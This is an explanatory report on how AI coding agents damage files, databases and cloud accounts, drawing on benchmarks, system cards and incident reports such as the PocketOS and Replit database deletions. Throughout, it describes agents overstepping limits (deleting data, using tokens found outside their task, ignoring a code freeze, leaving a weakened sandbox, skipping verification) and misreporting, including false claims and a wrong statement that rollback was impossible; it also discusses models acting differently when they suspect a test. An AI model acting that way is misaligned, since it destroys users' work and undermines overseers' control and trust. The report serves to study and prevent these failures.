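Some environment changes are more serious than others. Installing a package may be harmless in a disposable workspace, while switching a shared working copy to another Git branch can disrupt somebody else's work. How often an agent makes unnecessary changes depends heavily on the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in 53% of runs in OpenHands but 11% in smolagents, which had no terminal tool in these tests. The rate was 5% in Agno, where the model failed nearly all of the tasks. A low rate is meaningful only if the agent can also do the work, because an agent that does very little has few chances to cause damage.

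The environment figures have another weakness. To check the judging model, Do and colleagues had three people label 200 runs. On environment changes, the judge agreed with the human majority 92.5% of the time. But violations were rare in that sample, so a judge that flagged nothing would also have agreed with the people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

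Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was −0.01 for environment changes. Because violations were rare and the judge and the human majority disagreed on only 15 of 200 runs, a negative kappa means they never flagged the same run. Kappa for wasted resources was similar, at −0.02.

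Kappa tends to be low when one answer is very common, as Do and colleagues correctly explain, but the check still gives no evidence that the judge can recognise a real violation. The 53% figure therefore deserves less confidence than the deletion figures, which come from directly comparing files.

The benchmark appeared in October 2026, but all the models it tested date from 2025. Developers now use much more capable ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. The finding about the harness may hold for longer, because the effect depends on what tools the model has. The tasks are also narrow, and none involves a cloud account, a live database or a request to start containers, so the results can't show how often agents cause the damage developers fear most.

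### Instructions compared with restricted tools

Do and colleagues also tested ways of reducing violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding rules to the prompt, such as telling the agent to limit its changes to what the task requires, had little effect. The average across all 11 measures rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Agents also failed more of their tasks in both harnesses.

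Their own method, Code-Kit, combines such rules with five specialised tools. For example, one tool can replace the body of a single function but can't change the rest of the file. A separate model reads each request and selects the rules and tools that apply. Code-Kit cut the average to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands, and agents completed more tasks than before.

The improvement was smaller for the more dangerous actions. More than 40% of the reduction in smolagents came from agents reading the right files. Unrequested deletions fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%, and unnecessary environment changes rose from 6.5% to 7.4%. In OpenHands, the agent could bypass the specialised tools because it still had its general file editor and the shell.

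The researchers also tried Progent, an existing system that blocks forbidden operations during the run. They set it to allow only the file operations each task needed. Task failures fell from 32% to 29% in smolagents and from 40% to 30% in OpenHands, so on these tasks firm limits didn't make the agents less useful. But the researchers wrote a policy for each type of task in advance, which is much harder when a developer gives an agent an open-ended job.

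### The companies' own tests

AI companies test newer models than academic benchmarks usually do, and they publish many of the results in a system card, the document released with a model. Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 come in pairs, named Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

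The overall risk ratings in these documents mainly concern catastrophic harm, so a model rated low risk could still empty a test database fairly often. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating for version 5.2 in November was again low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it.

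Anthropic's general behaviour score has a similar limitation. It combines deception with willingness to help users do harm, so it can change without any change in how often the agent oversteps during ordinary work. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour by this measure, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

A sandbox test comes closer to what developers need to know. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop from 39% is a large improvement within a few months. But the sandbox was unusually weak, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday sessions.

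### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) examines what the system card for version 5.2 discloses about this. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity for signs that it regards a situation as a test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this belief appears to have influenced a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

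The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or take more liberties because it assumes nothing is real. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to behave consistently in both situations, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour.

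A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves the weakened sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the scenarios, the overall rate of 3.1% would imply a rate of 5.4% in the rest. That is still far below Mythos 5's 39%, so most of the improvement would be real. If it suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 78%. This second result is surely too pessimistic, since the model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea, and all of these percentages come from different tests. But nobody can say how far the true rate is from 3.1% without knowing how suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

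Records of real use largely avoid this problem, and they include a count of runs. Anthropic's sample of customers' agent actions is one such record, but an action that appears irreversible may be what the user wanted. To estimate how often agents do damage, Anthropic would also have to find out which of the seemingly irreversible actions were mistakes.

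## How do agents damage files they were not asked to touch?

A coding agent can destroy months of work with everyday commands, such as those that delete a temporary folder or tidy up a Git branch. The fullest record of how this happens is Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

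Zhong and colleagues counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 attack demonstrations, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They calculated the figures below from the 207 incidents and attacks. Each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

| Aspect | Results |
|---|---|
| Operation | Overwriting or altering files 44%, deleting them 39%, leaking secrets 17% |
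| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
| User's awareness | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, never noticed 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with much effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

In 40% of these cases, at least some data was permanently lost. That share is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general, because public reports overrepresent severe failures. The share of users who noticed the damage at once, 83%, is probably also too high, because users can't report damage they haven't seen. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user never noticed.

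An agent that keeps working without noticing the damage it has done is especially dangerous when nobody is watching. In one report, Codex deleted personal photos over two days, although the project's instruction file restricted deletions to the project folder. In another, Claude deleted 11 hours of output from an image-recognition model and restarted the job while the user was asleep.

Agents often have good reason to change files outside the project folder, because package managers write to shared directories and many programs keep their settings in the home directory. But a mistake there can affect the developer's other work. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, erasing the configuration and access tokens for all the user's other add-ons.

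### From a reasonable request to a wrong action

Zhong and colleagues attribute 76 of the 290 reports to the agent pursuing the wrong goal. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise some folders and archive whatever didn't fit a category. The agent deleted those files, which included years of teaching materials. In 50 reports, the agent pursued the right goal too broadly. When asked to delete the files it had created, Copilot deleted all of the project's code. Do and colleagues found a milder problem in their benchmark, where agents were unreliable at choosing which file to delete.

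In another 27 reports, the agent planned one action but wrote a command that did another. In a Unix shell, `~` stands for the user's home directory. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not mark the character as literal, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

*[Windows] Agent Shell* (Aleksey_Nm, 2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder in July after converting some spreadsheets. Windows misread the quotation marks around the folder's path and applied the command to the whole drive. The drive's log recorded about 210,000 deletions in 41 seconds. The temporary folder survived because the agent's shell was working inside it, and Windows does not delete files and folders that are in use. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed, even though the error messages listed system folders from the top of the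 drive.

Cursor confirmed the cause and said it knew of the pattern, but gave no date for a fix. Another thread, *Critical incident*, is about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder. There, Cursor pointed to brackets in folder names, which the two main Windows shells handle inconsistently.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, attributed the deletion to a clash between two variables.

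In other cases the user had explicitly forbidden the action. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of agents ignoring an instruction. One project's instruction file prohibited `git stash drop`, which permanently discards changes that a developer has set aside. Claude Code ran it anyway and destroyed three days of work.

An instruction can also disappear during the run. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses a long session into a summary, which may omit the user's rules. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 reports to this. In one, Claude Code had rules restricting its use of Git, but after compression it copied commits from the wrong branches and rewrote the project's history. A more obedient model would not have helped, because the rules were no longer in the text it was reading, so the harness has to restore them. Long unattended runs are most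 at risk because they go through the most compression and nobody is there to repeat the rules.

The harness can also destroy files. One version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, deleted recently edited files when the user cancelled a task. Cursor sometimes deleted a whole source file when the user clicked "Reject" on a proposed change.

Zhong and colleagues count the harness as a cause in 218 of 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105, with many reports in more than one group. These totals include complaints that a harness asked for approval too often, so they don't show that harnesses do more damage than models. Most reports in the user group involve people who had turned prompts off, often because of approval fatigue.

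### Why the wording does not predict the effect

The same command can do different things depending on where it runs, so someone reading it may not be able to tell which files it will affect. For example, `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder without a confirmation prompt. In one report, Claude Code tried to run it in a folder of build files, but the shell was in the wrong folder after the user interrupted it, and the command emptied the whole project.

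A sequence of commands that looks safe can also destroy data. One agent copied 110 legal documents from iCloud and then deleted the originals. But iCloud sometimes keeps only an empty placeholder on the computer while the contents stay online, and the agent had copied the placeholders. Copying before deleting is normally good practice, so a reviewer would probably have approved the commands.

Checks on a command's wording can still stop known dangerous patterns. After losing the drive, Aleksey_Nm wrote a script that blocks a recursive deletion if the shell is inside the target folder or the target is an entire drive. Anthropic changed auto mode in July 2026 so that it asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable whose value it can't work out. But these checks don't cover what a program such as `cargo build` does once it starts.

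Plain-language instructions protect files only if the model follows them. One developer documented repeated violations even though the model had read and acknowledged a 400-line file of rules. An agent that tries to comply can still break a rule like "Don't touch the live files" if it misunderstands what its command will do or doesn't know which files are live.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the site no longer shows the post. Antipov (2026) reconstructs the incident in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. However, the mechanism is well documented and had caused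 similar damage before.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the live files alone. The first 10 of 11 tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy the developer used for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

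The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder. Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* explains that the other folder can be on a different drive in the same computer. A mirror can use junctions to include a large folder without duplicating it. Deleting a file through a junction deletes the real file.

To delete a folder with everything in it, a script typically lists the contents, deletes each file and repeats the process in each subfolder. A safe script first checks whether a subfolder is a junction. If it is, the script removes the link without going inside. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

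The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026). A developer watching the session would have had less than two minutes to notice and stop it. A permission prompt would have helped only if the developer had read the script and remembered the junctions.

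Zhong and colleagues had already recorded a case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing extra working copies of a project and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug of this kind in the code that Claude Code uses to remove such copies. The fix could not protect the developer in September because the agent had written a new deletion script with the same flaw. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror might have stopped the script at the first junction, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

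### What Git misses

The project used Git, but its local history was inside the folder that the script was deleting. Git stores the contents of saved files and the record of changes in a subfolder called `.git`, along with an index that lists the names of the files it tracks. According to InternetUA, the index survived but the contents and history did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but had no data to restore the files from.

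A copy on another computer would have survived the script. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date remote copy, and Reddit users quickly criticised this. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. An agent ran a deletion in a project's top folder instead of its build folder, which removed the project's `.git` folder and at least 76 commits that the developer had not yet pushed to a server.

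Even a remote copy contains only what the developer has committed and pushed. Git doesn't track files outside the project, and developers often tell it to ignore large data files and files containing passwords. Work since the last commit is also at risk, and some Git commands can delete it. In one report, Gemini CLI destroyed 11.5 hours of work by running `git clean` and `git reset --hard`, which discard uncommitted changes.

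Recovery software is unreliable after a large deletion. A solid-state drive usually clears the freed space, so the software tends to recover file names without the files' contents, as Cursor warned Aleksey_Nm.

Snapshots, which preserve the state of a whole filesystem at a given moment, can recover files that Git never tracked. In one case, Gemini CLI deleted a backup of a project's Git history, and the user recovered it from a snapshot made by the filesystem ZFS. But rolling back a whole filesystem can erase unrelated work done since the snapshot. Filesystems like ZFS also store data in their own format, so developers have to move their existing files to use them.

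### Holding changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to make an agent's changes reversible without these drawbacks. It runs on Linux, between the agent's commands and the real files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the real files. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of everything the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to apply the changes, a decision the agent cannot make itself.

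YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so the user can later see what went wrong. OverlayFS, an existing Linux system that also keeps changes in a separate layer, needs a new layer for each snapshot. In the researchers' tests, it became slower as layers accumulated and failed at around 50, while YoloFS did not slow down.

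Undoing an agent's changes doesn't help once it has read a secret, so YoloFS can also block access to chosen files. Its rules apply to a file's location, whatever command the agent uses to reach it. By default, YoloFS asks the user for permission before a program opens files in their home directory. If a malicious library tries to read an SSH key during a build, the program pauses and the user sees which file it is trying to open. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access, so an unattended run can continue, though it may fail at a step that needed the file.

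### How well agents corrected themselves

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation or a code-checking tool that deleted source files. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script. In others the command was a compiled program with no source code available. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with three other harnesses. They did not tell the agents to look for damage.

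| Setup | Reversed the damage | Accepted the damage, but YoloFS held it for review | Damaged the files | Asked the user first | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Codex damaged nothing before asking for approval, but it asked only because its sandbox had blocked the command. The approval prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved it.

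The same model that had damaged files in ten tasks reversed the damage in eight when it used YoloFS, because it could see a list of changed files. For example, Claude saw that the code checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual for such a tool and went back to the previous snapshot.

In one of the three exceptions, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the other two, a script overwrote configuration files and Claude accepted the new contents as expected. An agent is least likely to catch damage that looks like part of the job, so a person still has to review the changes before applying them.

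That review was easy in these tests because each project had between 10 and 41 lines of code. A long session on a real project might change hundreds of files, and a harmful deletion would be much harder to spot. Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of such problems, 8 successes out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 90%. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, and newer models may do better with or without YoloFS.

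A second test used 112 simple tasks to check whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Average requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

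YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions in Claude Code, though Codex did just as well with its sandbox. The simulated user approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where possible, so the test measured how often each system interrupts people, but not whether they make better decisions when they see a file's location instead of a command.

### What undo cannot repair

YoloFS can reverse changes only until the user applies them. If the user approves a long list of changes without noticing a deletion, the deleted file can be recovered only from a backup.

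Developers have more trouble controlling what an agent reads inside the project than outside it. In the tests, agents could work on project files without asking permission. Many projects contain a file of passwords or access keys, and unless the developer adds a rule for that file, an agent can read it and send its contents over the network.

YoloFS also cannot undo what an agent does outside the filesystem, such as emptying a remote database, emailing a customer or deleting a cloud server, because it has no earlier version to restore. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems should offer the same protections by showing what an agent has changed, making changes reversible where possible and asking before irreversible ones.

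## How do agents misuse APIs and credentials?

A coding agent reaches a remote database, an email service or a cloud server through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests a program accepts from other programs. A request to a cloud provider's API names an operation, such as creating a server or deleting a disk, and its target. It also carries a credential, usually a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The provider's software carries out the request if the token is genuine and covers the operation, but it cannot check whether the token's owner wanted the operation.

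### Three kinds of misuse

A model can call a real function wrongly, call a function that doesn't exist, or make a valid call that nobody authorised.

*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts coding errors such as wrong calls and invented functions into types. In one of its examples, a model completing Java code left out a required parameter. Models also invented plausible-sounding methods and parameters, or chose a real method that didn't suit the code's purpose.

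Most of these errors show up quickly. If a function doesn't exist, the compiler or the service rejects the call before any data changes. A missing parameter usually produces an error message that the agent can read and act on. Some wrong calls get through. An agent that passes dollars to a payment service that counts in cents will charge customers a hundredth of the price, but a test that compares the charge with the price would catch this. Both kinds of coding error were rare among the failures Hasan and Biswas collected.

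An unauthorised call is more dangerous because it succeeds, and it can do as much damage as the token allows. Ordinary tests miss it because they check the code the agent leaves behind, and the agent may send the harmful request only once, from the shell. Even a test of the request itself would pass, because a call that deletes the right kind of object works as the API specifies. The call is wrong only because the user didn't want it, and no part of the software records that.

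### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, published the most detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

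To do this, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses with Railway's command-line program. According to Crane, Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production data.

The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person reading it in a permission prompt could have seen that it would delete a volume, but not which one. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The deletion removed the production database and its Railway backups. Crane says it took nine seconds.

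When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent was overeager in using a token it happened to find, and it also made an honest mistake about what the volume contained. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against taking such a confession at face value, and Breunig gives the same warning about agents' apologies.

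The agent also quoted one of the rules it had broken, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane treats this as proof that the agent ignored its instructions. Taken literally, though, the rule covers only Git commands, and `volumeDelete` isn't one. A person would understand that deleting a database is worse than a force push, but a written list of forbidden commands will always leave some out.

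### What Railway recovered

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the latest it could find, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

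Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but Railway didn't restore the data until about two days later.

The recovery seems to have been complete. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also says the data was restored "apparently in full". Chandler's later article, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026), says PocketOS had to rely on the three-month-old backup, but that was a stopgap. Railway told Chandler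 that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane had good reason to believe they were gone, because Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He couldn't restore a disaster backup himself, so his business depended on reaching the right person at Railway.

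### Who was responsible?

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He points out that PocketOS was paying for a flagship model and had put safety rules in its project settings, and that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destroying production environments. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on the platform.

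Cooper's statement to Leib described a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and called an old part of the API. That part lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an apparent staff member confirms that deletions made through the website already had a grace period. So Railway knew customers needed protection from accidental deletions but had left one route without it. A faulty script with the same token would have done the same damage, so calling the agent rogue doesn't explain that gap.

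Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with less access. Crane says every Railway token effectively has administrator powers. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment, such as staging. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

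These narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on what it can do there. If there was no such limit, a program with a token for managing the production site's web addresses could still have deleted the production volume. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, a system for granting limited access to an outside app, but OAuth was not meant for a developer's own scripts.

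Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Leib asked both companies for comment but reported no reply. Crane put off the question of how much the model itself was to blame.

PocketOS was also partly responsible. It kept a token with access to production in a file the agent could read, and its only other usable backup was three months old. "I thought we were protected," Crane told Leib, though he still uses AI every day.

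### Where one change would have been enough

Every step went wrong, and fixing any one of them would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to repair.

| What happened | Change that would have been enough | Weak point of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked for another token after a credential error | The harness blocks searches for credentials | The harness has to recognise the search |
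| It found a token in an unrelated file | PocketOS keeps production tokens where the agent can't read them | Developers often save tokens for convenience |
| The token worked on production | The token covers only staging | Work on production needs another token |
| Railway accepted the request without confirmation | A person approves the deletion by a separate route, such as a text message | Automated scripts have to wait |
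| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Railway holds the deletion for 48 hours | Somebody has to notice in time |
| The backups seemed to vanish too | PocketOS keeps a recent copy with another provider | Anything written since the last copy is lost |

The table omits a better prompt because it would only have made the deletion less likely. Crane similarly argues that the service itself has to enforce the limits. He suggests making users type the volume's name to confirm a deletion, but an agent that can send the request can probably also look up the name and send that. Approval by email has the same flaw if the agent can read the inbox.

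### The code freeze at Replit

Nine months earlier, an agent deleted a live database without having to look for a token. Entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service on which an agent builds and hosts an application. In July 2025 he declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported.

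The freeze worked only as long as the agent obeyed it, because the agent could still write to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Replit also used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent had legitimate access to that database for its development work, so a narrower token would not have helped much unless Replit had also created a separate development database. According to The Stack, Masad said the company had begun to separate development from production automatically "to prevent this categorically".

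The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried it himself and recovered the data. His application was only a demonstration, although the data was real, and heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work to the episode. At both companies, the first information about the backups was wrong. A developer who believes such information may rebuild from an old copy or overwrite recoverable data, so the provider's support staff should confirm a loss before anyone acts on it.

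Replit now keeps separate development and production databases. According to its documentation, the production database opens in read-only mode in Replit's database tool. Replit also advises users to check the project's stored secrets for other database connections before assuming that the live application uses the managed production database. The agent could still reach live data through such a connection, which the automatic separation doesn't cover.

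### Agents that reach for more access

A month before PocketOS lost its database, Anthropic published a case from its internal incident log in which an agent searched for other tokens after a login error. The PocketOS deletion began the same way. Auto mode blocks such searches because the token may belong to a different task, as PocketOS's did. But auto mode is part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using an Anthropic model in Cursor.

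The agent that guessed which job to cancel already had access to the cluster, a group of computers that share work, and it sent a correctly formed request. A credential that could cancel only that user's jobs would have protected colleagues' jobs, but the agent could still have cancelled the wrong job for the user.

In another case reported by Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, but auto mode stopped it before the role took effect. A test would not have revealed the mistake, because an administrator can read the bills too. Only an overly narrow role produces an error that the agent has to fix. People in a hurry can miss an overly broad role for the same reason, which may be how tokens like the one at PocketOS get created.

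Agents can also put credentials in the wrong place or skip a check. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to release software and, when a preliminary check failed, repeated the command with an option that skips verification. That option has legitimate uses, and using it was wrong only because of the circumstances.

Claude has also overstepped on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and reports minimal real-world impact in the cases Anthropic had found. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

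### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

The usual remedy, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give a program only the access its task requires. For a token, this means limiting which resources it covers, which operations it permits and how long it works. A token for PocketOS's web addresses would ideally have allowed only changes to those addresses.

Developers can restrict a token's permissions only as finely as the provider allows. If the provider doesn't let them limit which operations a token can perform, they can still keep the powerful token off the agent's machine and make the occasional production change by hand. This takes a few minutes each time. It also intentionally prevents the agent from completing tasks like changing production settings alone.

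Short-lived tokens address the problem of credentials left in forgotten files. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after somebody used it to change a web address, it probably wouldn't have worked when the agent found it. But expiry doesn't restrain an agent while the token works, and a program that renews its login automatically can keep access open for as long as the agent runs.

Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. MCP is a standard way of giving agents tools for an outside service. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. These restrictions apply only to requests that go through the MCP server. An agent with a shell can still send a request directly if it finds an older token on the disk, so Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's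 not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. Anyone who switches to the new connection should also cancel the old tokens.

Separate accounts for production limit the damage when a credential's scope is too broad. If the agent's login belongs to a development account with no rights in production, even an administrator's token from that account can't delete the live database. Railway similarly lets administrators restrict an environment within a project so that other members can't see its settings or logs. But the restriction doesn't stop an agent that uses an administrator's login, as it will by default on an administrator's laptop.

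Members without administrator rights can still release new code to a restricted environment by pushing it to Git. Once released, the code runs with production credentials. An agent that can't open the live database could therefore write a faulty migration and push it, and the production system would run it. Teams that want to prevent this need a person or an independent check to approve each release.

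### Delayed deletion and independent backups

After the PocketOS incident, Railway began applying its 48-hour deletion delay to API requests too. Users can cancel a deletion during that time, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. This protects customers even if an agent has an overly powerful token and nobody reviews its request.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS's customers would have noticed a missing database within hours. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end before the team is back on Monday.

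Delaying the deletion of a volume also doesn't protect the records inside it, because an agent with the database password can delete every customer record and leave the volume in place. Databases need a different safeguard, such as the point-in-time restore that Replit offers for production, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. The team then has to recover any legitimate changes made after that moment some other way.

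In March 2026, Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. He was using the agent with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description, while building a new website that shared infrastructure with the platform. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake and deleted the database while trying to remove them. Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services, which restored the database within 24 hours. He had to improve his own backups after the incident.

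Chandler notes that none of Grigorev's preventive measures changed the agent. Grigorev made more backups in more places, turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon, and began testing daily whether he could restore the data. He also concluded that he had been wrong to delegate Terraform's plan, apply and destroy commands to the agent, because reviewing them had been his last safeguard.

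A daily restore test would have shown Crane before April that his newest independent copy was three months old. The copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't access. If the laptop holds a token that can delete the backups, keeping them with a second provider won't protect them from an agent that searches for tokens.

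## How do agents run up compute, token and cloud bills?

A coding agent can run up bills with the model provider and in a cloud account, and its commands take up processor time, memory and disk space on the computer they run on, which may be the developer's own. The provider charges for tokens, which here are fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, not the access tokens that log programs in. Anything the agent creates in a cloud account costs money until somebody removes it, even long after the session ends. Developers tend to notice a frozen laptop at once and a token bill within days, but a forgotten cloud server can add to the bill for months.

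### How token use grows

A model keeps no memory between calls. Each time it has to choose an action, the harness sends it the whole transcript, with every earlier command and result. Suppose each round adds k tokens. The model reads k tokens in the first round, 2k in the second and nk in the nth, so over n rounds it reads

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2

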